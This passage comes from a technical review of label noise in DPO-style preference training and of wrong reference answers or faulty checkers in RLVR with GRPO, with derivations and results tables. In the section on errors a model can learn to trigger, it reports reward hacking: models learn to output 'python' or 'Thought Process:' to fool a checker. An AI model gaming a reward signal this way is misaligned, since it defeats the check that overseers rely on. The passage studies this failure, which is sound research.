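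No such method can identify flipped labels perfectly. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, deciding which from that label alone has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), even if the true margin d is known. This minimum is 12% at a margin of 2 and 50% at a margin of 0, where the responses are equally good and a flip would do little harm.

### What the experiments show

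Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews out of 1. With the flipped labels, rDPO scored 0.99, matching DPO trained on clean labels, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The task was easy, and they had removed pairs of similar quality before flipping any labels.

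Luo and colleagues ran a harder test on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with scored responses, and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's responses to those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so 50% means the two were equally good. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate.

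| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not tested | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Finding the flipped labels can't fully explain why the last two methods appear immune to flips. Luo and colleagues checked which pairs each method corrected. At a flip rate of 20%, exactly 20% of PLC-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, the share expected if it were spread at random. RW-DPO did better, with 43%, but it flagged less than a third of the flips. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage probably comes from a general restraint on training.

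The results for CompassDPO, which limits the influence of pairs with high losses, suggest the same. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on safety comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels. Plain DPO's win rate fell only from 44.2% with no flips to 41.8% at 30%. CompassDPO's lead over it shrank slightly, from 15.7 points to 13.3.

FA-DPO is the clearest case of a gain over DPO that depends on the amount of label noise. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with each method and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to those of the starting model. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPO won 62.9% of comparisons and FA-DPO won 65.1%. With 40% flipped, DPO fell to 56.1% and FA-DPO rose to 68.5%.

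However, these flips followed a pattern that suited the method. A logistic formula based on features of the responses determined which pairs to flip, and FA-DPO fits the same type of formula, though it uses only length. A method that assumes the right kind of rule can easily undo coherent errors, but real annotators may follow rules that nobody has thought to include.

A method built for random noise can do worse than no correction when the errors follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favored shorter responses, again on Pythia-2.8B. Dr. DPO, which guards against a worst-case mix of pairs, did worse than plain DPO once the length-dependent flips reached 20%. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply after a small change to the model, declined more gradually.

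All of these experiments were run by researchers who were proposing their own methods and also chose the settings for the rival methods. Im and Li, who were not proposing a method, analyzed DPO and two relatives with different loss functions after a limited number of training steps. If the two kinds of example are well separated in the model's internal representation, their bound on the error stays close to zero until the flip rate is near 50%, and the gap between that rate and 50% shrinks roughly as √(ln N/N) for N pairs. If the examples overlap, accuracy falls much earlier. Tests on Llama 3.1 with statements about personality and behavior were consistent with this analysis. Plain DPO may therefore tolerate many random flips on clear-cut comparisons, but real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close ones.

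### When both labels are right

Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer response A, a short answer, and 40% strongly prefer response B, a detailed one. If asked to score usefulness, the first group would rate A at 1 and B at 0, and the second would rate A at 0 and B at 10. The average rating would be 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But annotators report only which response they prefer, so 60% of the labels favor A.

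The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favor of A. This predicts that everyone chooses A 60% of the time, which describes neither group. No other pair of rewards would do better, because fitting the first group requires r(A) to be higher than r(B) and fitting the second requires the reverse. The labels also don't record how strongly the second group prefers B, since a mild preference would have produced the same labels.

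Labels can reflect the strength of preferences if people with mild preferences choose less consistently. If the first group picked A only 55% of the time and the second nearly always picked B, A would win 33% of the labels and the reward model would favor B. Whether the model favors A or B then depends on how careless each group is.

The trained model's answers exaggerate the split in the data. Under the formula for the best model, the odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time, even though its implied preferences match the frequencies in the data. Rafailov and colleagues want this behavior for factual questions, because a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people believe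 without repeating it half the time. When the disagreement is about taste, the same effect means the model rarely gives the response the minority prefers.

Treating the minority's labels as flips makes this worse. With ε set to 0.4, rDPO treats the 60–40 split as if everyone preferred A and 40% of the labels had been flipped, so it pushes the model towards certainty. When each pair has only one label, errors can't be distinguished from disagreement.

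Several labels per pair help to distinguish flipped labels from conflicting ones. Kim and colleagues average the votes for a pair into a share q. They then let the true share differ from q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ is a chosen constant, and train on the value in that range that gives the highest loss. The range is widest near an even vote, so the loss penalizes confidence most on divided pairs. With a single vote, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed difference is zero and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

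A model's margin is a poor substitute for extra votes from annotators. In MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, PLC-DPO gave "tie" an average weight of 0.081 for unanimous pairs and 0.090 for pairs with divided votes. The weight was higher for divided pairs, as it should be, but the difference is too small to identify individual disputed pairs.

### Borda count

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study labels that depend on hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is anything that influences the annotator but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The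 proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any reward to any response.

This follows from the slope of the loss, which is zero at the best fit. If we ignore a small penalty on large rewards, each response's predicted win shares then add up to the same total as its actual win shares. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so its actual total must also be higher.

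The example now includes a third response, C. The 60% group ranks the responses A, B, C, and the 40% group ranks them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now receives the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer A to everything else. Nobody prefers C to B, yet adding C to the comparisons reversed the order of A and B. A developer who adds weak responses to a dataset could therefore change which good response the trained model gives.

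Annotators can exploit this. If the 60% group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The resulting labels would be coherent errors, and collecting more labels from the same people would only reinforce them.

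Preference training can also favor the majority even when this seriously harms others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

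Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on the HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether a response refused harmful requests. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalizing responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The method needs no record of who gave each label, but it does not reveal what a particular user needs. For example, a chatbot advising students would still have to find out whether a student needed financial aid before deciding whether to mention the Pell Grant.

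## Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Scoring involves little subjective judgment, but a faulty checker or a wrong answer key can still reward a wrong response. The model trains on responses it writes itself, so an error affects training only if it changes the score of one of those responses.

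### How GRPO turns scores into training steps

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A checker compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a reward r of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

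Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model writes eight answers. Three say 12, two say 15, and three give other wrong numbers. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The table shows how these values change if the reference answer is wrong.

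| Reference answer | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "15" | Advantage of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 900 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference answer is 15, training penalizes every correct answer each time the question comes up, so the errors don't cancel. If it is 900, none of the model's eight answers matches, so all eight rewards are equal and the question has no effect. A wrong reference therefore does the most harm when it is a mistake the model tends to make.

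Most rewards can be right even when most references are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used the model's most common answer to each question as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that they rarely matched a wrong reference, so most were correctly marked wrong.

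### Checkers that err at random

Now suppose that the reference is right but the checker is unreliable. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. If r is the reward the answer deserves, the expected reward is

a + (1 − a − b)r.

If a checker gives a reward of 1 to wrong answers with probability a and a reward of 0 to correct answers with probability b, and all other rewards are accurate, correct answers receive 1 − b on average and wrong ones receive a. Correct answers therefore receive more on average as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the averages are 0.8 and 0.1. The checker's errors are random and independent across answers, so they cancel over many groups much as independent labeling errors do.

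Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this does to training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. It changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(1 − a − b)p²(1 − p)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if a + b is below 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and gets worse if it is above 1. The rate is also zero at p = 1, where there are no correct answers to reinforce.

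To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped some of the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| Wrong programs accepted (a) | Correct programs rejected (b) | a + b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% |
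| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. Accepting wrong programs did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same total error rate. The theory also predicts that random errors below the threshold slow learning without changing the final accuracy, but these runs were too short to test that. If training penalizes moving away from the starting model, as it often does, this prediction no longer holds and the final accuracy depends on the error rates.

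Other models tolerate random errors to very different degrees. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed all the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and reached 75.9% when trained without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. The errors could cancel only across questions, because every answer to an affected question had its reward reversed. The reversal also rewarded all wrong answers to a question equally, which may have helped because the model had no particular wrong answer to learn.

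### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers make systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Such a checker might reject 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. Language models used as judges often make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers that open with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

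A model can learn to exploit a pattern like this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Including the word always earned the reward, while other answers had to be correct, so training favored the word over the arithmetic. When the word earned the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because answering correctly earned it more often.

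The same thing happened with a real language-model judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Measuring a checker's error rate before training may not reveal this problem, since the model might rarely use the phrase at first. Patterns in what a checker wrongly rejects seem less dangerous. One model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

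### Large gains from incorrect answers

Early results suggested that wrong reference answers hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. For incorrect references, they used the model's most common answer to each training question, keeping only the questions where that answer was wrong. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

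| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions were written after the model's training data ended. Rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy there by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or from rewards for incorrect answers, and some got worse.

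Shao and colleagues concluded that training was bringing out abilities the Qwen models had already learned in pretraining. Their main example is writing Python code while reasoning, although the model cannot run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and about 28% of those without. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, although the share later fell when the reference answers were correct.

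Prompting alone could produce some of the same gain. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

The model's use of code can't explain the whole effect of the incorrect answers. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, training on incorrect references still produced the full gain on MATH-500, but less of the gain on harder tests. They suggested two other reasons. Many incorrect references were close to the true value, so rewarding matches to them may have rewarded mostly sound reasoning. An answer also has to be complete and properly formatted to match any reference, so rewarding matches to even a wrong reference trains the model to finish its answers in the required form.

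### Correct answers in the "incorrect" set

For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) read 20 of the supposedly incorrect references and judged eight to be correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the right answer in a different format.

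They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question. A program and a second language model compared these answers with the supposedly incorrect references. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 questions. A manual check of 100 of the final judgments found no mistakes. If only 16.4% of the original references were correct, however, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have contained unusually many correct references by chance, or the cleaned set may still contain some, in which case the measured damage is too low.

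Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model on the cleaned set. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct references, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier competition. In the original study, the difference on MATH-500 was only 5.0 points.

Rewarding incorrect answers beat rewarding formatting by 10.3 points on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments, but did 1.2 to 5.6 points worse across the benchmarks in Zhu and Kang's. Differences in training settings may explain some of this reversal, but it suggests that correct answers mislabeled as incorrect supplied much of the original gain. It also fits Shao and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong reference answer teaches the model little beyond the required format.

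Training on incorrect references also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The trained model scored higher than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop in which the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. The incorrect references were answers the model often gave, so it matched them easily, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references. The model's outputs also became less varied, which left it fewer chances to find a correct solution.

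### How the damage grows with the noise rate

Accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of incorrect references rose. Averaged over five benchmarks, it was 1.5 points lower with 10% incorrect references than with none, and 9.8 points lower with 100%. Zhu and Kang found that every noise rate they tested reduced accuracy. With symmetric label noise in image classification, by contrast, accuracy can stay nearly flat until the noise rate approaches a threshold.

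The model's reasoning also became shorter. On AIME problems, its answers averaged 1,343 tokens after training on correct references, 1,267 at 10% noise and 932 at 100%.

Zhu and Kang also tried using a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the reference answer to each question. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is consistent with the gains from coin tosses, because a coin toss rewards all answers equally often, while a random reference rewards only answers that match it. Most groups would contain no match and have no effect. But if one of 16 answers matched, its advantage would be 3.9, which would push the model strongly towards a wrong number. With no rewards for correct answers to counter them, such pushes could explain the decline, though Zhu and Kang did not test this.

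### Five improved algorithms

Several variants of GRPO might be expected to cope better with wrong references. Zhu and Kang tested five of them with 50% incorrect references:

- Dr. GRPO removes biases from GRPO's formula, including the one caused by dividing by the standard deviation.
- DAPO discards groups in which all answers earn the same reward, and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.
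- TIS adds to DAPO a correction for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model.
- SAPO adjusts the limits on how far each training step can change the model.
- PGFC, from Cai and colleagues, corrects for a known rate of checker errors. Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate.

None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct references.

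### Human errors in database queries

The incorrect mathematics answers came from a model, so Zhu and Kang also tested human errors. They used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary English with database queries written by people. One researcher corrected a random sample of 600 training examples and another checked the corrections. They found errors in 372 of the examples, or 62%.

Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were trained on either the original or the corrected sample. A model received the reward if its query returned the same result as the reference query. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one. PGFC did not reliably help, and models using it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected examples.

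This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that wrong references matter in practice. The errors are real, the models are larger and come from several families, and none of the references came from the models being trained. But 62% of the examples were wrong, so the result is little evidence about datasets with only a few errors.

### Correcting the reward for checker errors

PGFC failed in these tests because its assumptions hold for an unreliable checker but not for a wrong answer key. Cai and colleagues assume that the checker's two error rates, a and b, are the same for every question and answer, that they add up to less than 1, and that the errors are otherwise random.

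Their first method, backward correction, applies the idea of the unbiased loss to rewards. It replaces the recorded reward R with

(R − a)/(1 − a − b).

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect checker.

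In GRPO, this correction would normally have no effect because it shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group by the same amounts. The advantage formula undoes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in place of the usual advantages.

The forward correction, PGFC, needs only the rate b at which the checker rejects correct answers. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of only the wrong answers, which leaves more for the correct ones.

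To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Across four models and six mathematics tests, PGFC with this estimate raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over an ordinary rule-based checker. Using the small language model as the only judge did worse than the rule-based checker for all four models, and left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct below its starting accuracy.

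The corrections also worked in one test that violated their assumptions. Cai and colleagues made the checker reject 45% of correct answers in some formats but 5% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers in every format. Without correction, training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with PGFC raised it to 31.9%. The decline without correction is surprising because the checker still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones in every format. A total error rate below 1 may therefore not guarantee improvement when errors depend on the answer's format.

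A wrong reference breaks the assumptions more severely. If half the references are wrong, PGFC uses b = 0.5 for every question. The correct answer then always gets a weight of −0.5 on questions with a wrong reference, because the checker rejects it, and +0.5 on questions with a correct reference. These weights average to zero over the whole dataset, as the method intends, but a model that can tell the questions apart still learns the wrong answer to half of them.

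### Why random rewards can help

Zhu and Kang's results don't explain the gains from coin-toss rewards, which use no reference answers. The 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper attributes these gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%, in one round of training. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so only the limit on decreases affects it. Random pushes up and down therefore don't quite cancel, and on balance they strengthen what the model already tends to write. In the original experiments, random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, although single runs sometimes improved by chance.

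*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the remaining text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

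The gains may also look larger than they are because the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model under proper test conditions. Better prompts and answer formats could therefore produce some of these gains without any training. Shao and colleagues had already noticed that the model's starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

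*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested random rewards on an OLMo model, using strings of random tokens in place of questions. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. This supports the view that the prompt draws out an ability the model already has and that random updates sometimes reinforce it.

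The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* states that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML 2026 version recommends that future studies include random and other uninformative rewards as a control.

### Later tests of wrong references

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found more tolerance for wrong reference answers than Zhu and Kang did. The researchers replaced some of the references with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which should be the most harmful kind. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on less familiar graph problems, did worse once half were wrong.

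Rahman and colleagues mainly ask whether a model still improves on its starting score, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on correct references. A model that gains 20 points, when correct references would have given it 25, has still improved but falls 5 points short. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on questions that the model answered correctly some but not all of the time, which may have made learning easier.

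The difference between the model families seems to come from pretraining. Llama received almost the same training reward however many reference answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing them. A small Llama model had previously failed, but after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, it improved even with noisy rewards.

Wrong reference answers can also become more common during training if the model itself supplies the references. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Those answers had been getting less accurate before the decline, so each round of training reinforced more mistakes. Leaving out the questions with wrong majority answers kept performance stable.

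Leaving out doubtful questions may do little harm. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight questions with correct references, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points before its training reward leveled off. At that point, a model trained on 2,048 questions was doing no better on the mathematics tests. For a model with this much relevant pretraining, a small set of carefully checked answers could be more useful than a large set with many errors. Llama models needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully, so discarding data would harm them more.
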